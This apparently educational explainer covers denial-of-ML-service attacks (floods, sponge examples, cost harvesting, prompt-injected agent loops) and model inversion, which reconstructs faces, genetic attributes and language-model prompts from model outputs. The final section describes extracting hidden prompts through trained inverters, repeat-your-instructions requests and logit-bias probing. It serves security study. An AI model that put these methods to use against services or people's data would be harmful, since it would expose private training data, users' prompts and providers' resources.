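# Denial of machine-learning service: service disruption, model inversion and how they are classified

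## What do "denial of machine-learning service" and "model inversion" mean?

Denial of machine-learning service is a category of attack that makes a system running machine-learning models unavailable to its legitimate users, or so slow or costly to run that they can no longer rely on it. In a model inversion attack, someone works backwards from a model's outputs, or from the numbers inside it, to recover private data, either the examples used to build the model or an input from another person. Some lists of AI risks group the two together. An attacker can mount either by sending inputs to a model and studying what comes back, but the two attacks do different damage and harm different people.

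### A model behind an interface

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, which are the numbers inside it (a large model has billions), until its outputs fit the examples well. The owner then deploys the model on new inputs, and each run on an input is called an inference. A company trains a model once or occasionally, but every request uses processor time and electricity for inference, and a denial attack exploits this recurring use of resources.

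A clinic that photographs moles might want a classifier, a model that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, to separate harmless moles from those a specialist should see. The clinic would probably rent the model from a company that offers it through an application programming interface (API), an address where the clinic's software submits a picture and receives an answer. The answer may be just a label. Often it also includes confidence scores, the probabilities that the classifier assigns to each possible label, such as 0.93 for "harmless" and 0.07 for "suspicious". These scores are useful to doctors, because 0.93 and 0.51 call for different decisions. They are also useful to an attacker, because a small change to the picture usually leaves the label the same but shifts the scores slightly, and those shifts reveal information about the model.

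Language models, such as those behind chatbots, process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Providers commonly charge for each input and output token. The model generates its answer one token at a time, with a new round of computation for each. A request for a forty-page document therefore takes far more computation, and costs far more, than an equally long request for a yes or a no.

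The clinic has query access to the mole classifier, meaning it can send inputs and see the answers but not the parameters. An attacker with a paid or stolen account has the same access. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls an attack black-box when the attacker has query access at most and knows little or nothing else about the system. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's architecture. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge and may, for example, know the architecture but not the parameters. The NIST taxonomy treats black-box attacks as the most practical because they need only the ordinary interface, and justifies studying white-box attacks as a way to test against the worst case.

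MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, counts knowledge of the architecture, the parameters and the set of labels as white-box access. Anyone who downloads a model with published parameters has roughly this access, which makes that worst case more likely than it sounds. According to the same catalogue, black-box attacks are generally less effective and take more queries, through an interface that the victim may be monitoring. An attacker can partly avoid these difficulties by building a proxy, a stand-in model that resembles the target, and preparing the attack on it with full access before trying it on the target.

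### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists classify the damage from an attack as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and the mole classifier can suffer all three. Confidentiality is lost if an outsider uses the model to work out private details of the patients whose photographs trained it. Integrity is lost if someone alters a few pixels in a photograph so that the model labels a melanoma harmless. Availability is lost if a stranger overloads the company's servers and the clinic's requests time out all morning.

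*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, maps known attacks on AI to these headings. It lists computational waste under availability, and leaks of training data or users' inputs under confidentiality. An attacker can cause computational waste through crafted inputs or by tampering with the model.

The NIST taxonomy divides attackers' goals in nearly the same way, with "privacy" in place of confidentiality. Vassilev and colleagues define an availability attack as deliberate interference that disrupts other users' "timely and reliable access" to a system's services. "Timely" matters because a correct reading of a mole is of little use to the clinic when it arrives after the patient has gone home, even if the server never went down.

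Their availability category is also broad. It includes data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data until the model's accuracy collapses for all users, even though the model may still respond as quickly as before. (ATLAS also has a technique for degrading a model's performance, but it is named Erode AI Model Integrity.) Denial of machine-learning service is narrower, covering attacks that leave the model able to give good answers but make them too slow or too expensive for its users.

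### What the denial category covers

The Secure AI Framework (SAIF) is Google's guidance on protecting AI systems. Its list of dangers, Google's *Risks*, defines Denial of ML Service as reducing a system's availability by "issuing queries that take too many resources". The term covers several different situations. In a traditional flood, repeated queries can take a model offline if its API has no rate limit (a cap on how many requests each user may send in a given time) and no load balancing (spreading requests over many machines). An attacker can also spam a system with abusive material, in which case the bottleneck is the automated filters or human moderators that check it. Sponge examples are inputs crafted to maximise a model's energy use or response time. On a phone that runs the model locally, they can drain the battery and make the model unavailable, even though no server is involved.

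Some outages of model services have little to do with machine learning. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) point out that machine-learning systems remain vulnerable to traditional software and network attacks, including ordinary denial of service. Google's *SAIF Risk Map* makes a related distinction within denial of machine-learning service. Floods become possible when an application allows excessive access to a model, whereas energy-latency attacks, which include sponge examples, exploit how the model itself works. Google nonetheless assigns the whole risk to "model consumers", who build products on a model, rather than to those who train it. That assignment makes sense for floods but fits sponge examples less well, because the builder of a product can filter inputs and cap requests but usually cannot change the property of the model that makes a sponge example take so much computation.

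MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, organises ATLAS by tactics (an attacker's aims) and techniques (the means of achieving them). In release 2026.07, the relevant technique is Denial of AI Service, which MITRE describes as flooding a service with requests to degrade or shut it down. MITRE adds that attackers can craft inputs requiring "heavy amounts of useless compute". It considers this a concern because many AI systems depend on specialised hardware, which makes them expensive bottlenecks.

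The technique used to be called "Denial of ML Service". *ADAPT* (2024), a framework for automated penetration testing (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses), took it from ATLAS under that name and described only the flood. MITRE has since replaced "ML" with "AI" in this and other names. For example, Invert ML Model, which Kiribuchi and colleagues cited in 2025, is now Invert AI Model. Google has kept the older wording. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases, so more changes are likely.

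ATLAS treats Cost Harvesting, also called denial of wallet, as a separate technique in which the attacker deliberately drives up the victim's computing bill. It differs from resource hijacking, in which an intruder uses the victim's processors for their own purposes, because the cost harvester gains nothing from the computation and wants only to cause the expense. Cloud platforms that charge by use are the natural target. Many of them add machines automatically when demand rises, so the service may stay up while the victim's bill increases.

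The technique dates from 2021, but MITRE divided it into three sub-techniques only in March 2026. Excessive Queries means sending many ordinary requests that each take little computation. Resource-Intensive Queries means sending fewer requests that each take a lot of computation, such as very long inputs or prompts that require very long outputs or complex reasoning. Agentic Resource Consumption targets agents, which are language models that act through tools such as web search or code execution. An attacker inserts instructions into material the agent processes (prompt injection) or corrupts the data one of its tools supplies, and the agent then makes unnecessary, resource-intensive tool calls. It may also delegate tasks to itself in a loop.

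Cost Harvesting differs from Denial of AI Service only in the attacker's purpose. MITRE's account of Cost Harvesting includes delays and unavailability among the results. It also names sponge examples, under Resource-Intensive Queries, whereas Google puts them under denial of service. Like MITRE, Kiribuchi and colleagues matched energy-latency attacks to Cost Harvesting rather than to the denial technique. An operator can measure what a suspicious request costs but can't tell whether its sender wanted an outage or a large bill. It therefore makes sense to group a service that has become unaffordable with one that is slow or unavailable.

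Google's denial category includes overloading human reviewers, which ATLAS lists as a separate technique, Spamming AI System with Chaff Data. Chaff is junk input that triggers false detections, which analysts then waste time checking and correcting. The current version of the technique also covers agents. An attacker can swamp an agent's human supervisors with trivial events to audit or actions to approve, while the computers may keep running normally.

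MITRE also grades each technique by the evidence for it. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as "Feasible" if it has worked in a research setting, "Demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise (a rehearsed attack by friendly testers) or another demonstration on a realistic system, and "Realized" if a threat actor has used it in a real incident. Denial of AI Service is graded Demonstrated, while Cost Harvesting, its sub-techniques and chaff spam are graded Feasible. The grades don't measure how difficult a technique is. Excessive Queries, for example, is plainly easy to carry out, since it consists of sending ordinary requests.

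### Volume and cost per request

A little arithmetic separates the flood from the crafted input. Suppose a service can do *C* units of work per second and its legitimate users need *U* of them. An attacker sends *n* requests per second, each costing *c* units. Users start to queue when

*n* × *c* + *U* > *C*

and the attacker can get there by raising *n* or by raising *c*.

A flood raises *n*, the number of requests. Suppose an ordinary request uses one unit of capacity, the service can handle 1,000 units per second, and legitimate users take up 600. A flooder must then send more than 400 ordinary requests per second to overload the service. An attacker who has found an input that uses fifty times as much capacity as a comparable ordinary one needs only nine requests per second, because eight use up the 400 spare units. This ratio of 50 is the amplification factor. The two inputs must be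 comparable, because setting a long document against a short question would make almost any attack look impressive. If the service limited each account to ten requests per second, the flooder would need more than forty accounts, while the other attacker would need only one.

The two routes also require different resources and knowledge. A flood requires accounts, machines and bandwidth but no understanding of the model, since any request will do. Finding an input that takes a lot of computation to process may require experiment or inside knowledge, although Vassilev and colleagues describe energy-latency attacks as needing only black-box access. MITRE notes that a small number of heavy queries may be harder to detect and block than a flood.

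Attacks on agents fit this description less neatly, because the work multiplies inside the system. A single innocent request from a real user can set off hundreds of tool calls if the agent comes across planted instructions while handling it, and the attacker may never have contacted the service. Similarly, ATLAS describes attackers who add operations to a model's architecture so that every ordinary request takes more computation.

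### What model inversion recovers

In its older and more common sense, model inversion means extracting information about the training data. MITRE describes the technique Invert AI Model as querying an API strategically and using the confidence scores to reconstruct private information from the training set. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues makes a narrower claim, that inverting a classifier yields representatives of a class, which are images similar in meaning to those in the training set, but cannot directly reconstruct the training data. For the mole classifier, the result would be an image of a typical "suspicious" mole, which would do little harm to any one patient. In face recognition, where each class is a single person, the image would resemble that person.

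Kiribuchi and colleagues use "model inversion" only for recovering the class-level likeness. They use "data reconstruction" for recovering specific training samples from a model's parameters or internal representations, and "data extraction" for getting a generative model to output examples it has memorised exactly. Other writers use "inversion" more broadly, to include some of these other attacks.

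In its second sense, inversion recovers a particular input given to a trained model. The attacker reconstructs the input from the model's output or from some of the internal values the model computed to produce it. Kiribuchi and colleagues describe one such attack, called prompt stealing, in which the attacker tries to recover the text prompt behind an AI-generated picture. The prompt may be worth money, since people trade good prompts. One model describes the picture's subject, a second identifies the keywords that set its style, and their combined output closely approximates the original prompt. The attack harms the prompt's author, who need not appear anywhere in the training data.

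Membership inference and model extraction are easy to confuse with model inversion. Membership inference tests whether a record the attacker already holds was in the training set. Confirming that it was can be a serious disclosure in itself if the set consists of patients with a rare disease. Model extraction copies the model instead of the data, typically by training an imitation on the model's answers to many queries.

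The major schemes classify model inversion as information theft rather than service disruption. NIST lists it among privacy compromises, and ATLAS lists it under exfiltration.

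## How does model inversion reconstruct data from a classifier's outputs?

To invert a model, an attacker looks for the input, or the missing part of an input, that best explains an output. If the missing part can take only a few values, the attacker can try them all. An image has thousands of pixels, which can be combined in far too many ways to try them all, so the attacker has to search. Newer attacks differ from early ones mainly in how they search.

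### Inferring one hidden attribute

*Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) introduced model inversion in a study of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The correct dose can differ tenfold between patients. Too little risks a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. Two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, affect how the body handles the drug, so researchers build models that predict the dose from these genes and the patient's age, height, weight, race and other medicines. They often keep the patient records private but publish the model.

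Fredrikson and colleagues ran such a model in reverse, to predict a gene from a dose. Their attacker can query the model and knows the target patient's dose and some background, such as age and race. The attacker also knows how common each value of each attribute is and how large the model's errors tend to be, both of which studies commonly publish.

The attacker completes the patient's record with each possible version of the gene in turn, runs every completed record through the model, and checks how well the predicted dose fits the real one. Common versions of the gene get more weight than rare ones. In symbols, the score of a candidate value *v* is

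score(*v*) = Σ π(*y*, *f*(*x*)) × *p*₁(*x*₁) × *p*₂(*x*₂) × … × *p*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

The sum runs over every complete record *x* that has *v* as the value of the hidden attribute and matches what the attacker knows. The real dose is *y*, the model's prediction is *f*(*x*), and π(*y*, *f*(*x*)) is the probability that the real dose is *y* when the model predicts *f*(*x*). Each *p*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) is the share of patients who have the value *x*ᵢ for attribute *i*. The attacker picks the value of *v* with the highest score. If the attributes are independent and the attacker knows nothing else, no other rule makes fewer mistakes on average.

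When the gene is the only unknown, this amounts to Bayes' rule. Suppose that 30% of patients carry a certain variant, and that the observed dose has a probability of 0.7 in patients with the variant and 0.2 in patients without it. Then

P(variant | dose) = (0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.21 / 0.35 = 0.6

Before learning the dose, the attacker's best guess was "no variant". Now it is "variant", though with a 40% chance of being wrong. If only 5% of patients carried the variant, the same dose would raise its probability from 0.05 to about 0.16, and the best guess would still be "no variant". An attack can therefore leak information about a patient without making the attacker's best guess any more accurate.

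Inversion did better than guessing the most common combination of variants for only one of the two warfarin genes. VKORC1 has three possible combinations, and always guessing the most common one is right for 36% of patients. Inversion raised this to as much as 58%, about five percentage points short of a model that Fredrikson and colleagues trained specifically to predict the gene. For CYP2C9, always guessing the most common combination is right for 75% of patients, and neither inversion nor the specially trained model did better.

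The attack was also about three points more accurate on VKORC1 for the 2,644 patients in the training data than for 853 others. So most of the 22-point gain came from a general link between gene and dose, which exposes any patient whose dose is known, including people who never gave their data to the study. Partly for this reason, some researchers no longer count this kind of attack as model inversion. *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls it attribute inference because it recovers only part of a record. The paper keeps "model inversion" for attacks that rebuild a whole representative input.

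*Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) applied the method to decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple tests. The trees came from BigML, a commercial service where customers publish models, and the training data came from two lifestyle surveys. The attack needed only two to four queries per person but was unreliable. When it indicated that a respondent had watched pornography in the past year, it was wrong about 60% of the time.

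A white-box version did much better because the downloadable trees also showed how many survey respondents had followed each path. With these counts, the attack produced no false positives among people in the training data. It identified 21% of the respondents who had admitted to cheating on a partner, but fewer than 1% of those who had watched pornography. It was much less precise for people outside the training data, so, unlike in the warfarin case, much of the risk came from having taken part in the survey.

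### Reconstructing a face by following the gradient

The same 2015 paper extended inversion to faces. Each photograph had about 10,304 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. Even if every pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2 to the power of 10,304 possible pictures, too many for an attacker to test. But face-recognition services commonly return a confidence score with each name, and the attacker can use that score to tell whether a change to the picture brings it closer to the target.

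The attacker starts with the target's name and a copy of the model, and proceeds as follows:

1. Start from a blank image, with every pixel at zero.
2. Run the image through the model and read the confidence score for the target's name. The cost to be reduced is *c*(*x*) = 1 − *f*(*x*), where *f*(*x*) is that score.
3. Compute the gradient, a list of how much the cost would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. An attacker with the model's parameters can compute the whole list at once.
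4. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that lowers the cost: new *x* = *x* − λ × gradient. Fredrikson and colleagues set the step size λ to 0.1.
5. Where necessary, regularise the image, which means pushing it back towards something that looks like a photograph.
6. Repeat up to 5,000 times, stopping early if the cost stops improving.

Suppose that brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises the target's score by 0.0002. The slope is 0.02, so with a step size of 0.1, one step brightens the pixel by 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. That change is too small to notice in one pixel, but each step changes all 10,304 pixels, and a face appears over many steps.

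Fredrikson and colleagues trained three classifiers on seven black-and-white photographs of each of 40 people. The simplest was softmax regression, which has no hidden layers between the pixels and the scores. The second had one hidden layer of 3,000 units. The third, a stacked denoising autoencoder, had two hidden layers that compress the image before classifying it. Only the autoencoder needed the regularising step, in which the attack removed noise from the image and sharpened it. A reconstruction took 1.4 seconds on average for the simplest model, about 21 minutes for the second and 11 minutes for the third.

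To test whether the reconstructions were recognisable, the researchers hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw a reconstruction and five photographs, and either picked the matching person or said that the person was not there. The matching person was among the five in 80% of trials. In 10% of trials, workers saw an ordinary photograph instead of a reconstruction, to check how well they could match faces. None of the test photographs had been used as training data.

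Reconstructions from the softmax model gave the best results. Workers answered correctly 75% of the time overall, and identified the target in up to 87% of the trials where the target was present. Random guessing would have been right less than 20% of the time. Skilled workers reached almost 95%, but they were defined as those who had already scored at least 75% on five or more of these tasks, so a high score was expected. The other photographs were chosen at random from the database, so workers could sometimes rule them out by hair or glasses alone. The test shows that the images carried information about a person's appearance, but not that a stranger could pick that person out of a crowd.

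The two models with hidden layers produced worse images, a faint outline of a face from one and a blur from the other, but they were better classifiers. The autoencoder misidentified 3.3% of faces, compared with 7.5% for softmax regression.

### Why pixel search fails on deep networks

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses*, a survey of the field, that complex networks are particularly vulnerable because they are more likely to memorise details of their training data. The blurry images don't necessarily show that deeper networks are safer, because those networks may hold the information even if pixel search is a poor way to extract it.

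Peng, Han and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*. Almost every arrangement of pixels looks like television static. Natural images lie on a manifold, a thin curved surface within the space of all pixel arrangements. A face on this surface can change in relatively few ways, such as turning, smiling or ageing, whereas a picture in general can change in as many ways as it has pixels. A deep classifier learns from examples on the surface, and its training doesn't force it to give sensible scores elsewhere. A search that can change any pixel therefore tends to leave the surface and end at a meaningless pattern that scores highly.

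Peng and colleagues also measured how closely the gradient follows the surface, using the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the nearest direction along the surface. A score of 1 means perfect alignment. A random direction scores about √(*k*/*d*), where *k* is the number of directions along the surface and *d* is the number of pixel values. For a small colour image with 12,288 pixel values and a surface with 100 directions, that is about 0.09. In ordinary face classifiers, the gradients scored only slightly higher than random directions and stayed that low throughout the attack, even as the target's confidence score rose. Most of each step in a pixel search therefore adds noise.

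### Searching a generator instead of the pixels

The solution was to search only among realistic pictures. Generative Model Inversion (GMI), which a team led by Yuheng Zhang published in 2020, does this in two stages. First, the attacker collects public photographs of other people and uses them to train a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator network turns a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into a picture, and a discriminator network learns to tell generated pictures from real ones. Training the two against each other makes the generator's pictures increasingly realistic. Small changes to the latent code then turn one plausible face into another.

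In the second stage, the attacker leaves the pixels alone and searches for the latent code *z* that minimises

identity loss(*f*(*G*(*z*)), target) + γ × prior loss(*z*)

Here *G*(*z*) is the picture that the generator makes from *z*, and *f* is the model under attack. The identity loss is low when the model gives the target a high confidence score. One common choice is the negative logarithm of that score, which falls from about 3.0 at a score of 0.05 to about 0.1 at a score of 0.9. The prior loss is high when the picture looks unrealistic, and γ sets its weight in the total. Suppose one code has an identity loss of 0.1 and a prior loss of 4, while another has losses of 0.4 and 0.5. With γ at 0.1, the totals are 0.5 and 0.45, so the attacker prefers the second picture, even though the model gives the target a lower score for it.

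The generator also filters noise out of the gradient. Let *g* be the gradient with respect to the pixels, and let *J* be the matrix of derivatives of the pixels with respect to the latent code. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the code is *J*ᵀ*g*. A step of size η in the code then changes the picture by approximately −η*JJ*ᵀ*g*. This is always a combination of changes that the generator can make, so the part of *g* that would only have added noise drops out.

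If this explanation is correct, a classifier whose gradients lie closer to the surface should be easier to invert. Peng and colleagues tested this by training face classifiers to have such gradients. At a moderate setting, the attack's success rose from 77.9% to 80.8%, although the classifier's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 93.8%. At a stronger setting, the classifier's accuracy fell to 91.8% and the attack's success to 69.7%. The first result supports the explanation, but the gain was small. The second shows that alignment isn't the only thing that matters, because an attack can recover less from a classifier that has learned less about its subjects.

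### From GMI to the strongest current attacks

Later attacks kept GMI's objective and mostly improved the generator. According to Liu and Zhu (2026) in *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks*, KED-MI (2021) used the target model's predictions to help train the GAN, and searched for a distribution of latent codes instead of a single one. PLG-MI (2023) used the target model to label public pictures, then trained a generator that could produce faces for each label. Plug & Play Attacks (PPA, 2022) used a ready-made generator that anyone can download, so an attacker doesn't need to train a new one for each target. PPA's pictures are also larger and sharper than GMI's.

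PPA begins by generating many random faces and keeping those that the target model scores highest for the chosen person. It then improves their latent codes by following the gradient, while randomly cropping or shifting the picture so that the score can't depend on the exact position of a few pixels. Finally, it applies more random changes to the finished pictures and keeps those that still score highly. *From Head to Tail* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts the total at about 24,000 runs of the target model for one person. A white-box attacker can do all of this on their own computer. PPDG (2024) adds a step in which the attacker adjusts the generator using the first round of reconstructions.

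In *Confidently Wrong*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026) followed an attack on an undefended model step by step. The search usually starts at faces that look nothing like the target. The model gave high confidence only to a small region of faces around the true one, so the score rose gradually, and each rise brought the picture closer to the target's real photographs. They also measured how often the PPA and PPDG attacks succeed against undefended face classifiers, some of which recognised 530 people from the FaceScrub collection of photographs and others 1,000 people from CelebA. They counted an attack as successful if a separate classifier, which the attacker had not used, also recognised the reconstruction as the target.

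| Photographs and type of network | PPA success | PPDG success |
|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub, ResNet-152 | 85.9% | 87.3% |
| FaceScrub, DenseNet-121 | 90.1% | 95.7% |
| CelebA, ResNet-152 | 73.3% | 78.4% |
| CelebA, DenseNet-121 | 65.1% | 70.6% |

Random guessing would succeed about 0.2% of the time for FaceScrub and 0.1% for CelebA. The attacks' success rates are very high by comparison, although researchers disagree about how well such a score measures a picture's likeness to a real person.

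Peng and colleagues had obtained similar rates in 2025 by cleaning up the gradient further. Their method, AlignMI, makes 50 slightly altered copies of the picture at each step and averages their gradients, so that the random parts tend to cancel out. The better of its two versions crops, flips and rotates the copies. On a ResNet-18 FaceScrub classifier, it raised PPA's success rate from 81.5% to 93.8%, but the attack took 1.6 times as long. On larger networks, the success rate rose by 6 to 13 points and the attack took about three times as long.

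Comparing figures across the two papers is not a reliable way to rank the methods. Both teams ran PPA against a DenseNet-121 trained on FaceScrub, and the first measured 76.3% while the second measured 90.1%. On CelebA, the first measured 81.9% and the second 65.1%. The training of the target model evidently matters as much as the choice of attack.

An attack with a purpose-built generator can also take a long time. In *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline*, Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) used two older graphics processors to run GMI against a classifier that sorts pictures into ten kinds of object. Making ten pictures per class took about 12 hours with their quickest settings and 37 hours with more demanding ones. That is feasible for a determined attacker, but much longer than the 1.4 seconds needed for the simplest model in 2015.

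### Attacks that see only the confidence scores

The attacks since GMI described here are all white-box, because they need the model's parameters to compute the gradient. An attacker with query access can instead estimate the gradient by changing one pixel at a time and measuring how the score changes. Fredrikson and colleagues tried this in 2015. Each step needed two queries per pixel, or about 20,600 queries, and took 24 minutes at 70 milliseconds per query. They estimated that reconstructing one face would take 50 to 80 days on the two larger models, which required thousands of steps.

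Generators made black-box attacks practical because a latent code usually has only a few hundred numbers to search. The attacker can also search without a gradient. The black-box version of the MIRROR attack uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps the latent codes that score best, then combines and mutates them to produce the next generation. Another attack, RLBMI, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which changes to a code earn a higher score.

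These attacks still require a lot of queries. Li and colleagues note that commercial face-recognition services charge $0.001 or more per query, so 100,000 queries cost at least $100. A long series of requests with similar faces may also alert the provider, which can then cut off the account. Their own attack, SMILE, needs far fewer queries:

| Attack | Queries to set up | Further queries per person | Total for 1 person | Total for 50 people |
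|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLBMI | 0 | 80,000 | 80,000 | 4,000,000 |
| MIRROR (black-box) | 100,000 | 20,000 | 120,000 | 1,100,000 |
| SMILE | 2,500 | 1,000 | 3,500 | 52,500 |

SMILE reduces queries to the target by running most of the attack on a surrogate model. The attacker sends 2,500 generated faces to the target and trains the surrogate on the outputs. A white-box attack on the surrogate then requires no queries to the target, and its result is a good starting point for a short search on the target itself.

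Training a useful surrogate on so few answers is the hard part. When Li and colleagues sent 20,000 generated faces to a model that recognises 8,631 people, 66% of those people never came up as an answer, and only 9% came up five times or more. Doubling the number of faces barely helped, because the new ones mostly matched the same few people. SMILE therefore starts with an existing face-recognition model and retrains only its last layers. It trains three versions to give different answers, so that together they capture more about the people who rarely come up. At the prices above, 3,500 queries would cost about $3.50.

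Black-box attacks work on other kinds of biometric data too. Liu and Zhu used the reinforcement-learning method to attack a palmprint classifier that was 99% accurate. They counted a reconstruction as a success only if both the target model and an independent one matched it to the right person. By that measure, the attack succeeded 54% of the time.

Liu and Zhu also show that white-box access isn't always an advantage. Companies often compress a model by rounding its parameters and internal values to a small set of numbers, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. A rounded value doesn't change when the input changes slightly, so the gradient is zero or impossible to compute. When Liu and Zhu ran PLG-MI directly against compressed palmprint classifiers, it had no gradient to follow, but attacks that rely on queries don't need one.

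### Attacks that see only the label

When a service returns only a label, the attacker can't see the small shifts in score that guide the other attacks. Label-only attacks instead get their information from the decision boundary, where the model switches from one label to another.

The best-known example is BREP-MI (Boundary-Repelling Model Inversion, 2022). *PPO-MI* (2025) describes the attack as testing points on a sphere around the current latent code and using their labels to estimate the direction of the target class. Suppose the model labels the current code's picture as the target, and the attacker tests 100 points around that code. If 70 still get the target's label and the other 30 lie mostly to one side, the boundary must be on that side, so the attacker moves the code the other way. After many moves, the code lies deep inside the target's region, where pictures tend to be more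 typical of that person.

In an experiment by Jin and colleagues, BREP-MI succeeded 73% of the time against an undefended face classifier. When they defended the classifier by making its labels more stable under small changes to the input, the attack's success rate dropped to 4%. The result confirms that the attack depends on labels changing between slightly different pictures.

Other label-only attacks first turn the labels into something more informative. Liu and Zhu describe one that estimates the missing confidence scores from how far a picture is from the boundary. LOKT uses the labels to train surrogate models, then runs a white-box attack on them. Hiding the scores therefore makes inversion harder and more resource-intensive, but doesn't prevent it.

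### Training a model to run the classifier backwards

The attacks on faces described so far start a new search for every person. An attacker can instead train a second network, an inverse model, that takes a list of confidence scores and outputs a picture. To get training examples, the attacker sends many pictures to the target and records the scores that come back. The inverse model *I* then learns to undo the classifier by minimising the average of

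‖*I*(*f*(*x*)) − *x*‖²

which is the squared difference between the original picture *x* and the one that *I* rebuilds from its scores *f*(*x*).

Once trained, an inverse model can produce a picture in a single run, with no further queries. It can also be used for the second kind of inversion, recovering a particular input. An attacker who obtains the scores that the clinic's classifier returned for one patient's photograph can use the inverse model to try to rebuild that photograph, even if the patient was never in the training data. A label alone isn't enough, because every picture with the same label would lead to the same reconstruction.

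The scores don't contain enough information to reproduce the whole picture. A classifier for 530 people returns 530 numbers, while a colour photograph of the size used in recent experiments has about 150,000 pixel values. The inverse model fills in the rest with what is typical of its own training pictures, so some of the detail in a sharp reconstruction may come from photographs of other people.

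Until recently, the attacker needed real pictures similar to the target's training data. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (*Data-Free Model-Related Attacks*, 2025) instead used pictures from a commercial image generator. They asked the generator for examples of each class and discarded any that the target model classified differently. Generated pictures tend to be unusually clear examples of their class, so the researchers created less obvious ones by gradually adding noise to some of the pictures until the label changed. They then removed outliers and used the rest for the attack. They report that this worked about as well as attacks with access to the target's real training data and parameters. The method can also be adapted to a service that returns only labels.

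Inversion is especially effective against face-recognition encoders. An encoder turns each face into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for two pictures of the same person, and a system compares embeddings to decide whether two faces match. Companies may store embeddings in place of photographs, but an embedding describes a face in much more detail than a label from a fixed list of names.

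*DSCasConv* is an inverse model trained to turn embeddings from the ArcFace encoder back into faces. According to *DiffMI* (2025), it needed 6.4 million queries and a day and a half of training on two high-end graphics processors, and it worked only against ArcFace. *DiffMI* avoids this training by searching with a ready-made diffusion model, which generates a picture by gradually removing noise. Its reconstructions were only slightly less accurate than those of *DSCasConv*.

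*From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) compares four kinds of attack, including *DiffMI*, on ArcFace and a similar encoder, AdaFace. Depending on the attack, other face-recognition models accepted between 67% and 100% of the reconstructions as the right person. All four attacks did much worse against encoders built for images in general, whose embeddings contain too little identity information for current methods to use.

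## Can prompts and texts be recovered from what a language model outputs?

Before writing each token, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. This list is far longer than a face classifier's list of confidence scores. In Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta, it has 32,000 entries. An attacker can work out the prompt from these probabilities, and sometimes from the finished text alone. The prompt may be another user's private question or a system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company puts before each user's message to turn a general model into its own product.

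### Why the probabilities carry information about the prompt

Before each token, the model condenses all the text so far into a hidden state, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and uses it to compute a probability for every possible next token. Two prompts may both make "Paris" by far the most likely next word. But if one mentioned cooking three sentences earlier, "butter" might get a probability of one in a million instead of one in ten million. Anyone who can see all the probabilities can measure this difference, even though it hardly affects the reply.

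In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's next-token probabilities retain traces of earlier words. They replaced one word in the first sentence of each of 100 Wikipedia texts with a synonym and compared the probabilities before and after. One measure of the difference, which gives most weight to likely tokens, can fall to zero further into the text. The other, which counts how many bits change when each probability is stored as a 16-bit number, still showed a difference far from the replaced word. So the traces survive largely in the probabilities of unlikely tokens.

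The list of next-token probabilities is also large enough to encode a prompt. Identifying one token out of 32,000 takes about 15 bits, so a 64-token prompt takes about 960 bits, while 32,000 probabilities of 16 bits each take up 512,000 bits.

### Training a model to guess the prompt

The attacker in this study sees the model's probabilities for the token after a hidden prompt, but not the model's parameters or hidden states. Morris and colleagues trained an inverse model, or inverter, to recover the prompt from these probabilities. They started from T5, a small language model that takes in one sequence and outputs another. T5 takes each word as a vector of 768 numbers, so they cut the 32,000 probabilities into 42 pieces and fed these in as if they were a 42-word sentence. They collected 2.33 million prompts, each paired with the probabilities it produced, and trained the inverter on all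 but 1%, which they kept for testing.

The inverter recovered 27% of the test prompts exactly from the basic Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, and 23% from the chat version, which was trained further for conversation. Many other guesses had the right structure but the wrong names. For example, the inverter reconstructed a question about Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* as one about *The Catcher in the Rye*. For kinds of prompt it hadn't been trained on, exact recovery from the chat version fell to 8% for coding requests and 7% for a collection of conversations.

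A simpler attack is to ask the model to repeat its instructions. The best wording recovered 37% of prompts from the basic model, more than the inverter did, but no wording recovered any from the chat version.

Few services return the full list of probabilities, but some let users add a bias to a token's score to make the model use that token more or less often. An attacker can raise the bias on one token until the model picks it over its usual first choice. If the first choice has a log-probability of −0.5 and the other token needs a bias of 6.2 to overtake it, that token's log-probability is −6.7, or a probability of about 0.12%. Finding the exact bias takes a series of queries, each halving the remaining range of possible values. At 16 queries per token, covering the whole vocabulary takes about half a million queries for one prompt.

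### Compressing the probabilities over several steps

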